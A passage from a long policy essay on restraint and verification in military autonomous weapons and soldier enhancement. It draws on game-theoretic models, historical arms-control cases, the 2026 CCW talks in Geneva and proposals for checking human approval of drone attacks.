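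Observers learn more when a rival refuses to make an easy promise than when it makes one. A refusal would lower the observer's belief that the rival will hold back from 40 to 25 percent, a much bigger change than the promise would produce. Other governments would therefore learn almost nothing if the new Directive 3000.09 kept the phrase about human judgment, but they would certainly notice if it disappeared.

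The starting belief also matters. An observer who accepted Work's argument might begin at 10 percent. The promise would raise that to 11 percent and the costly act to 40 percent, still below one half. A mistaken theory about authoritarian states could therefore lead the United States to dismiss a Chinese signal that should have changed its policy. Chinese officials with a similar theory about the United States could make the same mistake.

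The percentages in the table are invented, but real evidence suggests that published principles are weak signals. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo that recommends real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies on global norms. Alissa Czyz, who led the Government Accountability Office's review of how AI projects apply them, told KJZZ that the memo was "not a department instruction". Some of the projects in the review had requirements that did not match it. A state that intends to cheat gives up very little by making a promise that its own defense projects don't have to follow.

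Budget requests are also weak signals that a state will push ahead. According to MeriTalk, the Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027 included $102.5 billion through reconciliation for advanced technology and autonomous systems, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Asking for money costs a government much less than spending it, so a Chinese analyst should give more weight to what Congress eventually provides.

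### Why an expensive signal can still fail

A cheater may be willing to sacrifice a lot to appear restrained if it expects to gain from the deception. Suppose a restrainer has the stag-hunt payoffs and a cheater has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if it cannot persuade its rival to hold back, because both sides then accelerate. Persuading the rival raises the restrainer's payoff to 3, a gain of 2. It raises the cheater's payoff to 5, a gain of 4, because the cheater then accelerates alone. The cheater would therefore make any sacrifice in advance that the restrainer would make.

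A penalty that applies only to cheating works better. If breaking its promise reduced a state's payoff by more than 2, the state would get less than 3 from accelerating alone and would do better to keep its word. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this logic to a scenario in which the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and those countries might attack first to prevent it. For them, restraint means convincing those countries that the United States would not use AI in this way. They reject costs paid in advance and fixed costs paid later, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed. They prefer penalties for breaking a promise, or deposits that a state gets back by behaving well.

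They see two further difficulties. The rewards of overwhelming power might be greater than any penalty a government would accept, and a state's intentions can change, especially once it has that power. The first is less serious for autonomous weapons, because they offer smaller gains, so smaller penalties might be enough. The second is just as serious for them. Suppose a costly act has made a rival 80 percent confident that a state will hold back, but each change of government brings a 20 percent chance that the new leaders will abandon restraint. The rival's confidence in continued restraint falls to 64 percent after one change, 51 percent after two and 41 percent after three. A policy that the Pentagon must review every year does little to reassure rivals about the next decade.

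### Signals that governments could send now

A government can make a limit harder to reverse by putting it into law. In the United States, a defence secretary can revise a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write some of the rules on autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or stop an attack. The military would have to record how the weapons selected targets, and log failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

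If it became law, the bill would be a stronger signal than a press statement, but a mixed one. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons worked as expected in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A rival could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to build many autonomous weapons and supervise them, but may lack the staff to supervise them.

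Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. A leader who broke a promise of restraint would then face more opposition at home. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consultation covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", but an attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

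Patell and Guest also suggest changing the rules for the Pentagon's most secret programmes. The defence secretary can limit reports on some of them to a few members of Congress and their staff. Ending that exception for weapons developed with AI would show that the government accepted more scrutiny, but it could alert rivals that such weapons were on the way. They see the same danger in updating Directive 3000.09, since other states might take a new version as a sign that the United States knew of new AI capabilities, and speed up their own work. The risk is probably greater if the update follows a public accusation against competitors. Explaining the changes to Beijing and Moscow beforehand might reduce it.

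A state could easily hold such talks without intending to hold back, but they have other uses. Diplomats can ask whether the rival believes the signals that are harder to fake, and repeated meetings give the rival a chance to notice if a new government's intentions have changed. Appointing officials with a record of caution might also help a little, although a foreign government may not know their record and can't be sure how long they will stay.

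Patell and Guest's strongest proposals are also the least practical. One is for a state to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. Another, taken from a 1987 idea by the engineer Eric Drexler, is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Phalanx comes fairly close, because its short range makes it useful for little except protecting the ship that carries it. For a drone that can fly 100 miles, the restriction would probably have to be in the software, and a rival would want to know that nobody could remove it.

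Signals about human enhancement are harder to design, because a law or punishment aimed at private scientists is weak evidence of what an army is doing. For example, China imprisoned He Jiankui. A government with no interest in genetically altered soldiers would have punished him, but so might one that was secretly working on them and wanted no competition from civilian laboratories. If both kinds of government were equally likely to punish him, an observer's estimate should stay at 40 percent.

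## When mutual restraint lasts

Even without a law or deposit to deter cheating, a state can punish a rival's cheating by giving up its own restraint. This threat doesn't work in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because there is no later round in which to carry it out. But great powers decide every year how to arm, and a state that expects to face the same rival for decades has more to lose by cheating.

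### Restraint in a repeated game

Suppose two states each hold back as long as they believe the other is doing so. If one discovers that the other has cheated, it accelerates and never holds back again. With the payoffs used earlier, each state gets 3 a year (R) while both hold back. A cheater gets 5 a year (T) until its rival finds out, and after that both get 1 a year (P).

Governments usually care more about this year than about later ones. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it comes in one year and 2.43 if it comes in two. Permanent mutual restraint is then worth R / (1 − d), or 30. If cheating goes unseen for k years, the cheater's total is

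[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint pays when this is no more than R / (1 − d), which simplifies to

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, restraint lasts only if the rival notices cheating within six years. Holding back is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival takes six years to notice and 30.9 if it takes seven.

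The table shows the longest delay, in whole years, that restraint can survive if R and P stay the same.

| Weight on next year (d) | T = 3.5 | T = 5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 13 | 5 |

The weight d also covers the chance that the arrangement will end for some other reason. Suppose a government values next year at 95 percent of this one and sees a 5 percent chance each year that war or political upheaval will end the arrangement. Its d is about 0.9 (0.95 × 0.95). If a crisis raises that chance to 15 percent, d falls to about 0.81, and restraint survives a delay of three years instead of six. This is one reason limits that hold in peacetime may fail in a crisis.

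In the model, the betrayed state can match the cheater as soon as it discovers the cheating. If it instead needs four years to build and field its own weapons, the cheater keeps its lead for those years too, so the betrayed state would have to discover the cheating within two years instead of six. This delay is a serious problem when armies adopt new technology slowly, but less so when the weapons are drones that a rival can copy in weeks.

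The model also leaves out the risk that one state wrongly accuses the other of cheating. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm ended cooperation, d would in effect drop from 0.9 to 0.855, and restraint would survive a delay of no more than four years. If states agreed to return to restraint after a few years of racing, they could recover from such mistakes, but the punishment for cheating would also be weaker.

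Another assumption is that the payoffs never change. A state that expected a secret programme to give it a decisive lead would worry little about its rival's later anger. A hidden weapon is also most useful if war breaks out before anyone discovers it, so a government that expects war soon has an extra reason to cheat.

Even when the condition holds, restraint isn't guaranteed. Two states that both accelerate every year are also in a stable position, because neither gains by holding back alone. They need some reason to start by trusting each other. In deadlock, where both prefer a race to mutual restraint, even instant detection of cheating would not help, because the punishment is the race they already prefer.

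### Why some limits held and others collapsed

In their study for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked for patterns in past attempts at arms control, asking whether states wanted a limit and whether it could work. A limit appeals more to states when a weapon has little military value or seems especially horrible, for example because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens stability. A limit is more likely to work if it is clear, armies can obey it in practice, states can check on one another, and only a few states have to agree.

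Whether restraint lasts depends mostly on a weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but states keep them because they are uniquely effective. Gas is useful too, since it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, but most armies have given it up, partly because they fear the enemy would use it in return. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had no such fear when it gassed its own people.

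Scharre and Lamberth found that whether a limit was legally binding made little or no difference. States broke their treaty promises about gas in the First World War. But in their account, the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement on anti-satellite weapons or neutron bombs and still refrained from pursuing them.

The table applies the study's conditions to three past limits and to possible general bans on autonomous weapons and human enhancement. The entries are rough judgements, since the study does not score the cases this way.

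| Limit | Military value | Horror | Clarity | Ability to check | States needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blinding lasers | Low | High | High | Fair, from injuries | Many | Held |
| No submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning | High | High | Fair, but hard to obey | Good | Few | Failed |
| No bombing of cities | High | High | Low | Good | Few | Failed |
| No autonomous weapons | High | Disputed | Low | Poor | Many | Undecided |
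| No enhancement | Low, except for stimulants | Varies | Low | Poor | Few for implants, many for pills | Not tried |

The ban on blinding lasers, adopted as a CCW protocol in 1995, forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. It allows "dazzlers", which blind them only briefly but serve much the same purpose in battle. The ban defines the forbidden lasers by their purpose rather than by technical details that engineers could change. By contrast, an 1899 ban on poison gas covered gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the gap early in the First World War. The laser ban has no inspectors, but it had held remarkably well when Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022. It is still a weak precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies gave up so little by accepting it.

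Between the world wars, governments agreed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. But a submarine has little room for extra people, and it is easy to sink once it surfaces to give a warning. Obeying the rule could therefore get its own crew killed. Navies showed some restraint at the start of each world war but abandoned it once these difficulties became clear.

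Restraint in bombing cities depended on fear of reprisal. According to the CNAS study, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. He had shown no such restraint in Warsaw in 1939, when Poland could do little to strike back. After German bombers hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and both sides went on to bomb cities heavily.

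Both of these limits failed even though cheating was easy to detect. A government knows quickly when its ships are sinking or its capital is on fire, so k was close to zero. But war made cheating more tempting and later years less important, and in the case of London a mistake looked like cheating. Three cases can't show which condition matters most, but they suggest that good monitoring is not enough to save a limit that armies find too burdensome to obey.

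### How autonomous weapons and enhancement compare

A ban on all autonomous weapons would do badly on most of these conditions. The war in Ukraine has convinced many armies that autonomy is useful. The weapons also cause no new kind of injury, because a drone inflicts the same wounds whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The moral objection therefore concerns the decision itself and the danger to civilians. Governments that think software will make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers may not see the weapons as horrible.

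Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to check because a rival can't see a drone's software from outside. Many states can build armed drones, but the United States, China and Russia could still agree among themselves to limit the most advanced ones. Scharre and Lamberth say that renouncing all military AI would be like renouncing industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. But states did ban particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, so a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon might work.

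New weapons are easier to limit than established ones in one respect, because armies do not yet depend on them and few officers have built careers around them. This advantage is fading for autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command shows.

Whether mutual restraint on enhancement would last depends largely on the method. A ban on modafinil would be hard to define, and the air forces that have approved the drug would probably oppose it. Genetic changes that soldiers' children would inherit are much more like blinding lasers. They have no proven military value, they provoke strong moral objections, and they are fairly easy to distinguish from changes that children don't inherit.

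A secret genetic programme may also be less of a problem, because k counts only the years in which the cheater has an advantage. If a state edited embryos, its rival would have about 18 years to find out before the cheater gained anything. By contrast, an update that let existing drones attack without human approval could bring an advantage the same day.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. The previous review conference, in 2021, ended with a vague instruction to consider proposals over ten days of meetings in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for that outcome.

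The next conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a new protocol within a year, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty and that Ukraine was among those that supported or would accept a protocol. But any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

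The conference gave the expert group until 2028 to produce an instrument. The group can also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reported. The mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

If Scharre and Lamberth are right that legal status matters little, the content of the instrument matters more than the dispute over whether it is legally binding. American and Russian pressure had already weakened the experts' September report, which the new talks will build on. At a preparatory meeting a few days later, Brazil complained that the report had also lost any mention of traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon reached its decision. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties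 to the Convention* includes a machine transcript of the meeting.

The report did make progress on clarity. Before the experts adopted it, their chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose, according to another United Nations transcript, so an army could not escape the rules by calling a weapon defensive. He also distinguished a particular formation from a whole class of targets, much as the American directive does, so the definition would clearly cover Harpy. The laser ban does depend on purpose, but purpose would be a poor test here because the same drone can guard a base or attack one.

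### What the United States, Russia and China want

At the September meeting, the United States asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply existing law to these weapons. By November it was proposing a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

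American opposition has become more open. In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were the only five states to vote against a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes an earlier resolution, from 2023, which also had five opponents, but the United States was not one of them. That resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report, so the change in the American vote partly reflects the stronger text in 2026. Support hardly changed, with 164 votes in 2023 and 163 in 2026, so a large majority has existed for years without changing the positions of the states whose weapons matter most.

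Russia went further in September. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including for humanitarian law. He wanted each state to decide how to keep the weapons under human control, which would give rivals almost nothing to check. In November Russia held up the conference's agenda on the opening day in a dispute over when, or whether, observers such as the European Union and campaign groups could speak. No other state backed its demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

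China's position is less clear. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, the head of its delegation to a security conference in Singapore, said that China opposed developing or using lethal weapons that lack human control. He also said it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are mature", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. In September its delegate in Geneva asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and in October China abstained on the UN resolution. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

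China gives up very little by supporting a treaty unless it has widened its 2018 definition of unacceptable weapons, which is so narrow that something like Harpy would remain legal. Meng's opposition to development still sounds like a step forward, since Human Rights Watch listed China in 2021 as wanting a ban on use only.

European governments are divided too, and less eager for a treaty than some reports suggest. Austria clearly asked for negotiations on a protocol, while the United Kingdom stressed preserving consensus. France, Germany and Italy did not ask for binding rules or a timetable in their September statements on the next mandate. France said the mandate could be one for negotiations but that it would accept whatever could win consensus. Germany wanted deeper work on a "meaningful instrument", and Italy wanted progress towards effective international governance. IBTimes UK, citing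 NPR, nonetheless listed all three among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Some of these governments may have hardened their positions by November.

States that want a treaty could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating one elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty might also stigmatize the weapons. But Singapore pointed out in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and operate such weapons. It would also do little to change what the United States, China and Russia expect of one another.

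### Understandings between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between two states avoids the difficulty of coordinating many. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and China's official summary both reported this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The limit is narrow and easy to understand, but almost impossible to check from outside. Both leaders probably gave up little by accepting it, since neither had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

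Biden and Xi's statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a later vote shows how narrow that was. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom were among nine states that voted against, while China was not, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution covered whole systems for command, control and communications, so voting against it does not mean that the four want AI to launch missiles.

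Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), while the Geneva conference was still arguing over its mandate. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentions it.

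Bessent gave two versions of it. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could rule out Phalanx in automatic mode. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would allow almost any autonomous weapon, including 500 Harpies sent towards an enemy coast, as long as a person ordered the operation.

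An unwritten understanding can restrain states, as the neutron bomb case suggests, but only if both sides know what it forbids. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. At present, American and Chinese officers could each believe that they were keeping to the understanding and the other side was breaking it. In a repeated game, such a false alarm could end cooperation.

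### Narrow limits or a general ban

A general ban would remove the most danger if every state obeyed it, but it would also give states the most reason to cheat, because a lone cheater would face rivals with no autonomous weapons. Suppose the yearly payoffs were 3 for mutual restraint (R), 1 if all sides armed (P) and 9 for cheating alone (T). With a discount factor (d) of 0.9, restraint would survive a delay of at most two years before rivals responded to cheating. The ban would also cover automatic missile defences such as Phalanx, and few navies would accept losing them.

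A narrower ban would leave the most useful weapons legal, so a state would gain less by cheating. If the yearly payoffs were 1.5 for mutual restraint (R), 1 for a race (P) and 1.75 for cheating (T), restraint would survive a delay of ten years. But mutual restraint would then be only 0.5 a year better than a race, compared with 2 under the general ban. China's definition is an extreme case of this trade-off, because a ban on weapons that nobody wants could last indefinitely without changing anything.

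The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a more useful compromise. In its working paper for the September talks, it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, as opposed to a school or bridge that troops are using. Anews reported that the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Harpy and Phalanx could remain legal under these rules. Armies would give up less by agreeing now than after software can reliably recognise soldiers.

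Some of the proposed limits are clearer than others, though. A ban on targeting people applies everywhere, like the ban on blinding lasers. Whether a weapon is "unpredictable" is a matter of degree, and rules about where and how an army may use the remaining weapons look more like the old rules on submarines. Complicated rules worked in American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles, but those treaties involved only two states and limited what they held in peacetime. Governments would probably do better to agree on the ban on targeting people now than to wait until they have settled everything else.

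The great powers do not appear to be holding comparable talks on enhancement. The CCW experts' mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and NATO's principles on enhancement do not bind China or Russia. A ban on genetic changes that soldiers' children would inherit looks like the most promising first step. No state is known to have soldiers with such changes, so leaders have little reason to spend time on a ban, but governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them.

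## Checking whether a rival keeps its word

A state can punish cheating only if it finds out, and in the repeated game it had to find out within six years. Its rival could make this easy by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States rarely agree to this, even when they have nothing forbidden to hide, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it.

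### How much inspectors can safely see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem. State A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either spends resources on a response, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement of their disputes. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. If an investment fails, B has to try again. A may detect a failed attempt, and inspectors make detection more likely.

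A deal has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough to deter B from cheating, and the inspectors must not learn so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the deal. If later rounds count as much as the present one, B is deterred when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an investment produces a weapon in one round, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward A can withdraw if it finds out, G is what B gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If λ were 20 percent and the other values stayed the same, A would have to detect about 88 percent.

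Suppose that A detects 10 percent with its own satellites and spies, and that attacking B would leave A 4 points worse off than keeping the deal. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection makes an attack 1 point more attractive, B can safely let detection rise to 50 percent, and any level between a third and a half would support a deal. But if inspectors would see more secrets at each site, so that the same increase in detection makes an attack 2 points more attractive, the safe limit falls to 30 percent. No deal is possible, because A needs at least a third.

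If A's own spying is good enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If inspections reveal only whether B is complying, the states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can give inspectors more access until A is satisfied. This second result assumes that enough access will expose cheating, which is reasonable for missile silos but doubtful for software.

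### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq is the most persuasive of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Almost all the obstruction involved sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear inspectors even when there were no weapons to find.

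Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track its construction. A country could turn airliners and conscripts into a military force much faster. Allied inspectors had successfully checked limits on armies and air forces in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept inspections at home because they would have exposed its military weakness, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

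The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972, a change Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) needed inspectors because the missiles were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants, so the two sides settled for narrower checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one of the tools used, a neutron detector that could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

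Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, which also involved other disputes. The arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. States also sign many agreements without inspections. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight. Some of those may have relied on spying, as the naval treaties did.

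How much checking is enough is also a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

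### Two features of dual-use technology

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how much this hinders arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions of a technology and how widely it has spread through military and civilian life. Telling the versions apart depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. If a technology is widespread, an inspector who examines one use may learn about many others.

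They rated 24 technologies, including the four in the first rows below. They did not rate human enhancement or autonomy as such, so the other rows are rough judgements based on their definitions.

| Technology | Telling permitted from banned | Spread | Prospects for a verified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easy | Niche | Best |
| Warships | Easy | Wide | Modest, mainly through spying |
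| Nuclear technology | Hard | Niche | Modest, with intrusive inspections |
| Drones since 2006 | Hard | Wide | Worst |
| Software for autonomous attack | Very hard | Wide | Worst |
| Stimulant pills | Hard | Wide | Worst |
| Brain stimulators | Hard | Fairly niche | Poor, because use leaves little trace |
| Brain implants | Device easy, purpose hard | Niche | Modest, with medical examinations |
| Gene changes | Hard | Niche, within a wide industry | Poor to modest |

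Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. States have failed to agree on limits for almost all of them. Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, who point to better satellites. By the early 1970s Soviet military missiles sat in underground silos and no longer looked like space rockets, so American analysts could tell the two apart without better satellites. The change in the missiles and the improvement in satellites probably both helped.

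A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to check than a ban on armed drones. Inspectors looking for armed drones must tell a military drone from a civilian one, while those looking for autonomous weapons must tell apart two armed military drones when only one needs a person's approval to attack.

### What could show that a person approved an attack

The two drones can have the same body, camera, computer and warhead. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann explains that armies would regard an inspection of the control software as far too intrusive. Even a clean result would mean little, because a crew could upload a different version after the inspectors left. In the model, this means B can arm almost at once and inspections barely raise A's chance of noticing.

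Limits on visible hardware would avoid this problem. If states banned all armed drones, inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he accepts that they will not give them up. States could instead limit the computers that drones carry. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. That seems too confident, since Harpy finds its targets without advanced AI.

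Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 that armies record human approval and let an international organisation check the records later. ICRAC, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, sets out the same idea in its *Working Paper #2* (2018). For each attack, a recorder at the control station would store the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. A second recorder on the drone would store the time the drone fired.

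The army would keep these recordings and give inspectors only a hash of each, a short code that reveals nothing about the recording but changes if anyone alters a single bit of it. Months later, inspectors could ask for the recording of a particular attack, compute its hash again and check that the two match. If 5 percent of the recorded attacks had really been autonomous and inspectors could recognise them, checking 60 at random would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

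The codes prove that nobody changed a recording afterwards, but not that the scene in it was genuine. An army could film an operator pressing a button that did nothing, or leave its autonomous attacks out of the records. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as wreckage or witnesses, to notice a missing attack. The scheme also requires a working radio link at the time of the attack, so it would expose or rule out attacking through jamming, which is the use armies most want from autonomy.

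The scheme checks attacks rather than weapons, which is a larger problem for great powers. The United States and China are at peace and have no attacks on each other to check. Either could keep an autonomous mode on its drones, never use it, and switch it on in the first hour of a war. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which software blocks the use of force unless each designated officer's separate check allows it, but it leaves applying this to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. A rival would still need to know that nobody could remove the block.

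Inspection after incidents has similar limits. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and parts from crashed drones, and a drone with no means of receiving commands was probably acting alone. Kallenborn suggests two further signs, reactions too fast for a person and swarms too large for the available pilots. But an army could hide fast reactions by programming a short delay, and a large swarm may only be following routes that people set beforehand. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

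Tests on agreed software are meant to catch cheating before an attack. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes that inspectors examine only the part of a drone that releases its weapon and trace where its commands come from. If the commands could come from a part that the army keeps closed to inspection, inspectors would assume that AI might control the weapon. The army could then register a hash of the approved code so that inspectors could spot later changes. This is much less intrusive than reading all the software, but a command that arrives by radio could come from a program at the control station instead of a person, so inspectors would have to check the station too.

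Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adding a tamper-resistant processor that could prove a drone was set to require human approval. Rivals would have to trust the factory as well as the design. Aarne and Petrie calculate that thoroughly testing one device in every thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Most of their plan concerns the most powerful AI chips, and they think states could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. The cheaper processors in many drones would probably fall outside the plan too.

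### What a medical test could show

Inspectors could check for human enhancement by examining soldiers. Brain implants are the easiest enhancement to find, because their electrodes show up on an X-ray or other scan. The scan does not show what an implant is for, since the same device might control a patient's tremor or help a healthy soldier steer drones, and its software can be changed as easily as a drone's. But few healthy people of military age have electrodes in their brains, so a state would struggle to explain why several soldiers in one unit had them.

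Drugs can be detected only for a short time. About 3 percent of a dose of modafinil is left after roughly three days. A laboratory can find small traces, but a unit with a week's warning could stop taking the pills. Some soldiers would also have prescriptions for the drug. Electrical stimulation through the scalp is even harder to detect, because the current leaves nothing in the body for a routine test to find.

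Whether a test can detect a genetic change depends on how the change was made. Treatments that add an extra copy of a gene often use a shortened version that does not occur naturally in human DNA, and anti-doping laboratories can look for it. A small edit to an existing gene can look exactly like a natural variant. If scientists edited an embryo, comparing the child's DNA with both parents' might reveal the change, but the parents would have to cooperate. Every child is also born with dozens of new mutations, so inspectors would need to know which gene to check.

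Medical inspections also face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To check pilots or special forces for banned enhancements, inspectors would have to identify them, and would probably learn how many were available and how healthy they were. A state might let a neutral laboratory take the samples, but it would still worry that some of the laboratory's staff were spies, as some of the inspectors in Iraq were.

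Sport offers the best evidence of how such testing works when people try to beat it. Laboratories typically find banned substances in about 1 percent of athletes' samples or slightly fewer each year. Using anonymous surveys at two competitions in 2011, the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 44 percent of athletes at the world athletics championships and 57 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5 and 3.6 percent of the drug tests there were positive. Other researchers have argued that the survey estimates are too high. Some athletes may also have stopped doping months before they were tested, so the gap does not measure how often laboratories miss a drug that is present.

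An arms inspector has an easier task than a sports official in one way, because an inspector can expose a programme without catching every soldier in it. If each test had a 1 percent chance of exposing an enhanced soldier, testing 100 enhanced soldiers would give a 63 percent chance of at least one positive result. But this assumes that the tests are independent, and they would not be if the army ordered everyone to stop taking a drug on the same day.

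A government can also corrupt the tests. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and replaced them with clean ones. The fraud became public two years later, when the laboratory's former director described it to reporters. Laboratories can store samples and retest them later for drugs they cannot yet detect. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes, but often years after they had won their medals.

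### How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons

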